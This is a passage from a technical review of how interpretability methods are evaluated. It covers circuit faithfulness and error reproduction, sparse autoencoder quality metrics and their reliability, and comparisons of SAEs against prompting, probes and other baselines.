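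In one of their examples, component A does a task perfectly by itself. Two other components always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. With zero ablation, the results are as follows:

- The circuit with A and +1 fails, because nothing cancels the +1. It therefore counts as incomplete, and removing the +1 makes it complete.
- The circuit with all three components is faithful, complete and minimal. Removing either constant alone ruins the output, so each one looks necessary, although the pair contributes nothing.

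The first verdict follows from the definition of completeness, which has to hold for every set of missing components, including the empty set. When no components are missing, the completeness test is the same as the faithfulness test, so an error in the faithfulness score carries over into completeness. The second verdict arises because the minimality test evaluates components one at a time, never as groups.

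Some published circuits contain unnecessary parts. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found that removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits they tested had little effect on how well those circuits approximated the model.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should also explain its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues measured agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Their team overlaps with Geng and colleagues'. On IOI, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its mistakes.

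The published IOI circuit comes close to doing that. Under mean ablation its faithfulness is 0.956, where 1 is a perfect match, and it agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right. But it reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors and gives the correct name on the rest. The table compares the circuit with those from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

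| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness, mean | Faithfulness, resample | Errors reproduced, mean | Errors reproduced, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 11.4% | 17.6% |

Models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and near ties are hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close to a tie. On IOI the gap remained, with the published circuit reproducing 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors under mean ablation. On some multiple-choice science questions from MIB, the gap shrank or vanished. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. Gemma-2 got 38.4% of the questions available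 to the search in one set wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the correct choices and 54.4% of the wrong ones. There are exceptions, such as Docstring under mean ablation, where the EAP-IG circuit reproduced slightly more of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%).

The IOI results also suggest that the ranking of methods can depend on the ablation, which Geng and colleagues didn't test because they compared circuits only within one method. When the four methods are ranked by how close their faithfulness is to 1, Edge Pruning comes last under mean ablation and first under resampling. The circuits are the same in both cases, so their different sizes can't explain the change, but selection might, because the researchers had used resampling to select the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits. When the methods are ranked by how well their circuits reproduce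 the model's errors, Edge Pruning comes last and EAP-IG first under both ablations. EAP-IG's lead is less informative, because its circuit is far larger than the other automatically found ones.

Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to restore at particular positions in the sentence, to find out what the published circuit was missing. With 63 additions, the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of errors. Biasing the published circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers.

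Some of the restored heads carry information about the object. In "Courtney gave a bone to", for example, they change how the circuit suppresses the repeated name. When the researchers replaced this information with what the heads carry when the object is a snack instead, the circuit again chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts where it had newly reproduced the model's errors. This fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's finding that the object matters. It also changes the conclusion about GPT-2 small, because Wang and colleagues' account of how the model chooses a name involves only the names and their positions. The change is modest, since it concerns fewer than 1% of prompts and Zhang and colleagues traced it in a single circuit.

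## Quality scores for sparse autoencoders

Researchers can at least score a circuit by comparing its output with the full model's, but they have no such reference for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They use proxy metrics instead, most of which originated in a few papers from 2023 and 2024.

### How an SAE can learn the wrong features

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat h$ of the activation:

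$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and biases $b$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of $z$ can be exactly zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of these directions. Researchers often call the SAE's features latents to distinguish them from the model's true features.

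The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and few active latents, and an SAE can do well on both with the wrong features. Suppose the model builds the activation (3, 4) from two separate features, using 3 units of the direction (1, 0) and 4 units of the direction (0, 1). An SAE could instead use a single latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty grows with the sum of the strengths, which is 7 for the true pair and 5 for the single latent. If the two features usually appear together in these proportions, training favours the single latent.

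Nested concepts cause a related problem, called feature absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives the example of pigs and mammals. An SAE with one latent for each concept has to activate both on text about pigs. It can activate just one if it instead learns "pig" and "mammal, except pigs", which is sparser but harder to interpret.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for a good measure of SAE quality in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential study from the AI company Anthropic, but wrote that they "have yet to find anything satisfactory". One candidate was the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data, but it didn't generally match their sense of which features were interpretable. They instead combined four kinds of evidence: inspecting features by hand, checking how often each one was active, measuring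 reconstruction error, and experimenting on toy models with known features.

### The scores of 2023

Later papers mostly took over the parts that are easy to compute:

- L0 is the average number of active latents per input.
- Reconstruction error is the average squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. Researchers often report it as explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation.
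- Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.
- An automated explanation score measures how well a language model can describe what activates a latent.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) takes two metrics, L0 and loss recovered, directly from Bricken and colleagues. The paper warns that these metrics don't fully capture an SAE's quality and adds a manual check of the features.

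The explanation score came from research on neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 text that strongly activated a neuron and asked it to describe what the neuron responds to. They then had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the description alone and compared the predictions with the real values. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that researchers including Bricken and colleagues applied similar techniques to SAEs.

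The choice of test passages affects this score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores were much lower on random passages alone than on a mixture that also included the passages with the strongest activations. The SAE features still beat the baselines on the random passages.

In SAEBench's simpler test, a language model describes a latent, and a judge uses the description to predict which of 14 passages activate it. Ten of the passages are random. If the latent is inactive on those ten and active on the other four, a judge that always answers "no" would be right on 10 of 14, or 71%, and a score of 80% would be only about nine points better.

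### Loss recovered and the choice of ablation

To compute loss recovered, researchers run the model three times on the same text and measure its cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. They leave the model intact in the first run, substitute the SAE's reconstruction in the second, and substitute zeros in the third. The score is the share of the zeros' damage that the reconstruction avoids:

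$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

In a hypothetical example, the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.3 with the SAE and 10.0 with the activations set to zero. The SAE's score is (10.0 − 3.3)/(10.0 − 3.0), or 96%. If the researchers use mean ablation instead and the ablated loss is 5.0, the same SAE scores (5.0 − 3.3)/(5.0 − 3.0), or 85%, although it still adds 0.3 to the original model's loss.

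At a single site (one place in one model), the original and ablated losses are the same for every SAE, so using a different ablation changes the scores but can't change their order. It can change the order when the SAEs are at different sites. In the table below, SAEs A and B reconstruct the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer adds its output to, while SAE C reconstructs the output of a single MLP layer. The original loss is 3.0 throughout, and all the numbers are invented.

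| SAE | Loss with SAE | Loss, zero ablation | Loss, mean ablation | Recovered, zero | Recovered, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, residual stream | 3.30 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 96% | 85% |
| B, residual stream | 3.50 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 93% | 75% |
| C, MLP layer | 3.02 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 95% | 93% |

A scores higher than B under both zero ablation and mean ablation. A also scores higher than C under zero ablation, even though it adds fifteen times as much to the loss, but it scores lower than C under mean ablation.

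In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) expected SAEs on the residual stream to recover a much higher percentage of the loss than SAEs on a single layer, even when they did more damage, so they advised researchers to record the raw losses too. They thought mean or resample ablation might be more principled, but kept zero ablation "to stay consistent with prior work". Their SAEs generally had about 20 active latents and recovered 80% of the loss, which they compared with the 79% that Bricken and colleagues had reported. But the earlier SAE reconstructed an MLP layer and theirs reconstructed attention outputs, so the similar percentages are weak evidence about which SAE is better.

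The score can also make a large loss of performance look small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss under zero ablation, but that with the SAE in place, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The two figures are compatible because reducing a large model's loss even slightly takes much more compute.

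*Gemma Scope* (2024), which released SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the raw increase in loss as its main measure of fidelity. Yet later papers kept the zero-ablation formula, including SAEBench (2025) and two that propose new SAE designs, *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Using the formula does little harm when researchers compare SAEs at the same site, as in SAEBench's main comparison, because the raw increase would rank them in the same order.

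### High scores without the true features

A more serious problem is that an SAE that reconstructs activations better may have worse features. Researchers can check this on synthetic data, where they choose the true features and add them together to make artificial activations.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on synthetic data made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four explained 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7–9%. A researcher looking only at explained variance would have rated all four equally. The paper also shows that SAEs with partly random, frozen weights come close to fully trained ones on several standard scores.

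Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 known features in a space of 768 dimensions. Some of their features tend to appear together, and others form hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". They scored SAEs in two ways. For the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they paired each latent with a different true feature and averaged how closely the directions matched. For F1, they treated each latent as a detector of its closest true feature and combined two measures of its accuracy:

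$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of a latent's activations on which the true feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active.

The SAEs ranked differently on reconstruction and feature quality. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain whatever remains of the activation, had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages the smallest to learn general concepts. They had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, but their F1 peaked at about 0.88, whereas classifiers trained directly on the true labels averaged 0.97.

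Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, which made the feature directions overlap more. The explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs then rose, while their MCC and F1 fell. These SAEs were apparently using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

Synthetic tests don't settle which design is best, either. Matryoshka SAEs were among the three designs that recovered few features in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, and TopK, which did best there, wasn't among the designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained. The two experiments also used different data, and nobody knows which data is closer to a real language model. But both show that SAEs with equal or better reconstruction can have much worse features.

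### SAEBench becomes the default suite

SAEBench was a response to this reliance on reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent and still explain nothing. They therefore collected eight metrics, most of which were originally tests of something else, and ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven types.

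| Metric | What it tests | Original use |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well? | Scoring SAEs |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model describe when a latent is active? | Explaining neurons |
| Sparse probing | Can one or a few latents identify a concept, such as the language of a text? | Finding neurons for particular contexts |
| RAVEL | Can an edit change one fact about a city or person but not others? | Comparing interpretability methods |
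| Feature absorption | Does a latent for a first letter miss some of the words? | Studying one failure of SAEs |
| Unlearning | Can an edit remove dangerous biology knowledge and spare the rest? | Removing knowledge from a model |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Can deleting latents remove a classifier's bias? | Correcting a classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does deleting one concept's latents leave other concepts alone? | Correcting a classifier |

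SCR and TPP both adapt SHIFT, a method that Marks and colleagues had published in 2024 for removing unwanted associations from a classifier. In SHIFT, a person looks through the SAE's latents and deletes those that shouldn't matter. Success means a better classifier. Karvonen and colleagues automated the procedure and used the result to judge the SAE:

1. Train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier can rely on gender as well as profession.
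2. Find the latents most closely associated with gender and set them to zero.
3. Test the classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.
4. Compute how much of the possible improvement the deletion achieved:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on the balanced set, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 65% to 75% and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is 95%, the SCR score is 10/30, or 0.33.

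TPP extends the idea to several classes. Researchers train one classifier per class and delete the latents most important to one of the classifiers. The score is the drop in the targeted classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others' accuracy. If the targeted classifier's accuracy falls by 20 percentage points and the others' falls by 2 on average, TPP is 0.18.

In SHIFT, a poor result means the whole procedure failed. SCR counts a poor result against the SAE, although the automatic choice of latents or the training of the classifier could also have caused it.

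The suite changed the ranking of SAE designs. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics, including SCR and TPP, despite losing to TopK on loss recovered. On the smaller Pythia-160M, they had no such advantage on SCR, perhaps because a small model represents professions and similar concepts less clearly. Karvonen and colleagues warned that some of their metrics were noisy and cautioned against combining them into a single score. They also found that SAEs trained on a model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the finished model, but argued that TPP can't fairly compare two different models.

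Other authors soon cited the suite as a precedent. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), for example, supports its use of L0 and a loss-based score by calling them "widely used metrics" and citing SAEBench.

### Repeating a test on the same SAE

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits six of SAEBench's metrics. Chanin also co-authored SAEBench, so the criticism comes partly from within the project.

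The simplest check was to run each test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed, which determines choices such as which examples to sample. Any difference between runs is then noise. The table gives the standard deviation of the five scores and the variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs' scores that a researcher can trust after testing each SAE once. The number of latents is how many the test uses or deletes, and sae-probes is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5.

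| Metric | Average | Standard deviation | Variation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

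Two SAEs' scores must differ by about 3.93 standard deviations for a single test of each to show reliably which is better. For TPP with 50 latents, this gap is nearly as large as the score itself, so another SAE would have to score about 0.18 to be shown to be better. With 10 latents, TPP averages only 0.025 and the gap is 0.039, so a single comparison couldn't show that another SAE was worse even if that SAE scored zero.

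Repeating the test helps. Averaging three runs per SAE reduces the gap to about 2.3 standard deviations by Chanin's formula, although the paper's appendix gives 1.6.

The percentages exaggerate the contrast between metrics because each one is a standard deviation divided by an average. TPP with 50 latents and SCR with 500 have almost the same standard deviation (0.021 and 0.022), but their percentages are 23% and 6.2% because their averages are 0.094 and 0.351. Probe accuracy never gets close to zero, which makes its variation look small.

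### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and ran the tests at 28 points during training. BatchTopK is like TopK, but lets some inputs use more latents than others. Most of the scores rose, but TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when the tests deleted 50 or more latents. When they deleted 10, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, TPP rose for all four SAEs, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

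The number of latents deleted matters for SAEBench's published ranking, because Karvonen and colleagues deleted 20 in their main results. With 20 deleted, TPP rose for three of the four SAEs, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. The failures with 50 or more latents are therefore not direct evidence against the published TPP results, but the problem with SCR does affect the published setting.

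A metric may be sound even if its score falls during training. Training improves reconstruction, but it could also make feature absorption worse, and a good test of how well an SAE separates concepts should then give a lower score. To rule out this explanation, researchers need SAEs whose true quality they can measure.

### Comparing the scores with known features

To run such a test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on the synthetic data from SynthSAEBench and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. The table shows how closely each metric's ranking of the SAEs matches their ranking by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The sparse probing row covers single-feature tasks.

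| Metric | Latents used or deleted | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

With 10 latents, TPP does not distinguish SAEs with better features from those with worse ones. SCR looks good with 10 latents but is misleading with 500, where better SAEs tend to get lower scores. Even at the 10-latent setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs got a higher SCR score than a perfect SAE Chanin included, which used the true features.

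The checks give conflicting results for TPP with 500 latents. Its score correlates fairly well with MCC but falls during training on a real model. Its correlation with F1 is −0.49, so it ranks the SAEs in roughly the wrong order by that measure.

SCR also depends on details that have nothing to do with the SAE. Its correlation with MCC falls from 0.79 to 0.54 when the classifier trains on batches of 64 examples instead of 16 (these figures include the perfect SAE and some deliberately damaged ones). On three variants of the synthetic data, the correlation ranges from 0.90 to −0.10, but Chanin trained only five SAEs on each variant, and a correlation across so few can vary widely by chance.

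### Telling similar SAEs apart

Authors who propose a new SAE design usually compare it with close relatives. To see whether the metrics can detect such small differences, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds, and measured them at nine points in training. For each metric, Chanin then divided the variance of the scores into three parts and computed the share due to the choice of variant:

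$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded 0.20. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error and the proportion of latents that are ever active. The other three were sae-probes with 1 and with 5 latents, and RAVEL's disentangle score. For SCR with 10 latents, the share was 0.09, so the random seed and the moment of measurement accounted for nearly all the variation.

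Reliable metrics can still disagree about which SAE is best. One variant had the best reconstruction error on all three seeds, while a different one consistently scored best on sae-probes with 5 latents. On nine other metrics, each seed produced a different winner. This is weak evidence against those metrics by itself, because Chanin calculates that three different winners would occur 38% of the time if the winners were random.

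When the share is low, an author who trains each variant once and reports the highest score will often be reporting a result that is due to luck. The metric may still be sound, because the four variants may be about equally good at what it measures. The metrics agreed better when the SAEs differed more, with an average rank correlation between metrics of 0.44 for the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, compared with 0.08 for the four similar variants.

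### Which scores to keep

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and reporting by default the reconstruction measures, both versions of sparse probing, RAVEL's disentangle score and automated interpretability. Chanin also suggests that future tests use more datasets and train the classifiers more reliably. The suite had already moved in this direction when sae-probes was added after the original publication.

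Dropping SCR and TPP makes a faulty decoder harder to detect. In another experiment, Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each latent was still active on the same text but wrote the wrong direction into the model. The scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability barely changed, because they depend only on when latents are active. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. Without SCR and TPP, RAVEL is the only one of the six audited metrics that can detect this damage, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL has datasets only for Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction error would also reveal a shuffled decoder, but it doesn't measure whether the features are the right ones.

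Chanin ran the audit's training experiments on one language model and most of its synthetic comparison on one set of artificial features, which Chanin had helped design. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so nobody has checked them against known features in this way. The audit also leaves out unlearning and feature absorption, in the case of absorption because the metric diagnoses one specific failure. The evidence against TPP with 10 latents is strong, since the score is noisy and unrelated to MCC in the main synthetic test. The evidence is weaker for rejecting SCR with 10 latents, because its correlation of 0.65 with MCC is about as good as that of sparse probing, the kind of test Chanin recommends keeping.

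## Which baselines were left out of the comparison

A comparison can mislead even if its metric is sound, because it may omit the strongest baseline. Suppose a new method scores 70 on a good test and an older one scores 60. The new method is better than the old one, but if a simple technique that nobody ran would have scored 85, readers who rely on the comparison will choose the wrong method. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran several of the missing baselines against SAEs, and the SAEs often lost.

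### The opponents in early SAE papers

The influential SAE studies of 2023 claimed that SAE features are easier to interpret than the units people had examined before, and they chose their baselines accordingly. Bricken and colleagues compared features with the neurons of the same layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* compared them with single dimensions of the activations, random directions, and the directions found by PCA and ICA, two older statistical methods for splitting data into components. None of these baselines learns from labelled examples.

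Neurons are the right opponent for a claim about readability. But researchers soon wanted to use SAEs for steering, which means changing what a model writes, and for detecting concepts in text. Simple tools already existed for both jobs:

- Prompting tells the model in words what to do.
- A supervised probe is a classifier trained on activations from labelled examples.
- A difference-of-means direction is the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that don't.

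In 2024, Anthropic amplified one feature in its model Claude, which then kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The study didn't compare this with a prompt asking Claude to keep bringing up the bridge.

Later papers mostly replaced the 2023 list of baselines with earlier SAEs. A new design had to reconstruct activations better than previous designs at the same sparsity, and SAEBench mainly ranked SAEs against one another. Such comparisons can show progress among SAEs, but not that any of them beats a linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) looked for cases where SAEs had helped with a practical task and found only a few, each a single detailed example with baselines of varying rigour.

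### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) put the omitted tools and SAEs through the same two tests. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the automatic descriptions that the website Neuronpedia publishes for Gemma Scope's SAEs. For each concept, the supervised methods could learn from 144 short texts, half of which contained the concept.

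In the detection test, a method has to distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, some of which use a related word in a different sense. The score is the AUC, which is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it.

In the steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Most of the internal methods steer by adding a direction $w$ to the activation $h$ with strength $\alpha$:

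$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best one on five instructions and scored it on five others. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of such ratings. A model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned against excessive drinking. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. A model steered towards China recommended Beijing to someone who had asked about Montgomery, Alabama. It got 0 for the instruction and therefore 0 overall.

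The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Labelled examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Yes | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
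| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, published labels | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Prompting beat every internal method on average, and its lead over SAEs was larger on the larger model. The difference of means also steered better than SAEs, although the gap was small at the later layer of each model (0.178 against 0.151, and 0.158 against 0.140). But SAEs steered better than two other simple baselines, linear probes and PCA.

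Most of the SAEs' deficit on detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the latent that best matched each concept, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Counting the words in each text, without using the model's activations, gave 0.914. A high detection score on these texts is therefore weak evidence that a method has found anything interesting in the activations.

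Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues still thought poor labels partly explained the SAEs' low scores, because automatic descriptions tend to pick out particular words and miss abstract ideas.

### The reply in defence of SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced those labels. Their procedure pairs SAE latents with the tags that users had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball":

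1. Measure the share of each post's tokens on which a latent is active, and predict the tag if that share exceeds a threshold.
2. Score every pair of latent and tag with a version of F1 adjusted for how common the tag is.
3. Drop tags with too few posts and latents that seem unlikely to affect the output much.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs.

Using Gemma-2-9B, they chose the steering strength for each pair based on 20 answers at each strength. They describe this as a change from AxBench, which they mistakenly say used one strength for all features. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also chose the strength separately for each concept, though from fewer answers.

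With tags from several of the forums, SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' published labels, and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's. The gain therefore seems to come from choosing better latents and labels. The selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their published labels, so the choice of latents mattered apart from the labels.

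These results are good evidence that some SAE latents can steer a model well, but weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA, because the two scores were measured on different concepts. In AxBench, a method has to produce whatever concept it is given, whereas the new procedure keeps only the concepts that the SAE represents best. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. LoRA might therefore have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun it.

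Prompting still scored higher overall, although the gap in the rating for the concept alone mostly closed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers couldn't steer well with SAEs. They suggest that comparing SAEs with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That training is irrelevant to a user who only wants to control the model, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to know what a latent does. If amplifying a latent makes the model talk about dinosaurs, "dinosaur" is probably a good label for it, even if a prompt would have worked better.

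### Probing with SAEs

Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. For each dataset they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on those. They compared it with five standard kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

They asked what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the standard methods. The practitioner picks the method with the best AUC on validation data and then uses it on new test data. If an SAE probe gets 0.93 on the validation data and logistic regression gets 0.92, the practitioner picks the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then gets 0.90 on the test data and logistic regression would have gotten 0.91, adding SAE probes has lowered the practitioner's test AUC by 0.01.

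With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. SAEs didn't help on average with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. Validation data can't be trusted to pick a method when training labels are wrong, so the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression in that setting and found no advantage. SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99), but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French.

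Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. They used a single dataset, which may explain the difference, but Kantamneni and colleagues also suspected that the baseline was weak. For the SAE probes, the Anthropic researchers took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and for the baseline they took the highest value of each raw activation dimension. The peak of a single raw dimension usually means little, whereas a latent's peak may show that a concept appeared somewhere in the text.

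Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets, and using each latent's maximum over the whole text raised that share to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60, so the change may rest on only a few datasets. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* (2025), the two lead researchers, Kantamneni and Engels, recall that promising SAE results repeatedly misled them until they built stronger baselines.

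A team at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a safety task. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that weren't in the training data. Linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect. Probes on about 20 SAE latents fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new data, and further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse, which suggests the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

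Sam Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, objected that such tests don't measure what SAEs are for. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce better probes, because a linear probe can combine whatever directions it needs. Marks saw more promise in problems where nobody has labelled data for the unwanted concept, such as removing gender from a classifier of professions. But the simple baseline of deleting gendered words from the text also did well there. Marks took this as a sign that the task was easier than expected, and still thought SAEs could help with harder versions.

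SAEs helped both teams find faults in their data. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text did not match many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models contradicted 25% of the labels they checked. Logistic regression could also reveal the problem, but the single latent was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because a classifier with one input is less able to fit wrong labels.

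### SAEs with random parts

An SAE whose training has partly failed is another useful opponent. If it scores as well as a normal one, the score can't be evidence that training found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines on real model activations:

- In the frozen-decoder SAE, every latent keeps a random direction, and the SAE learns only when to activate it.
- In the frozen-encoder SAE, random directions determine what each latent responds to. The SAE still learns the activation thresholds and the decoder.
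- In the soft-frozen SAE, decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which means staying within about 37 degrees of it.

The table shows averages over three random seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents in Gemma-2-2B. The last column gives the RAVEL score for editing facts.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
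|---|---|---|---|---|
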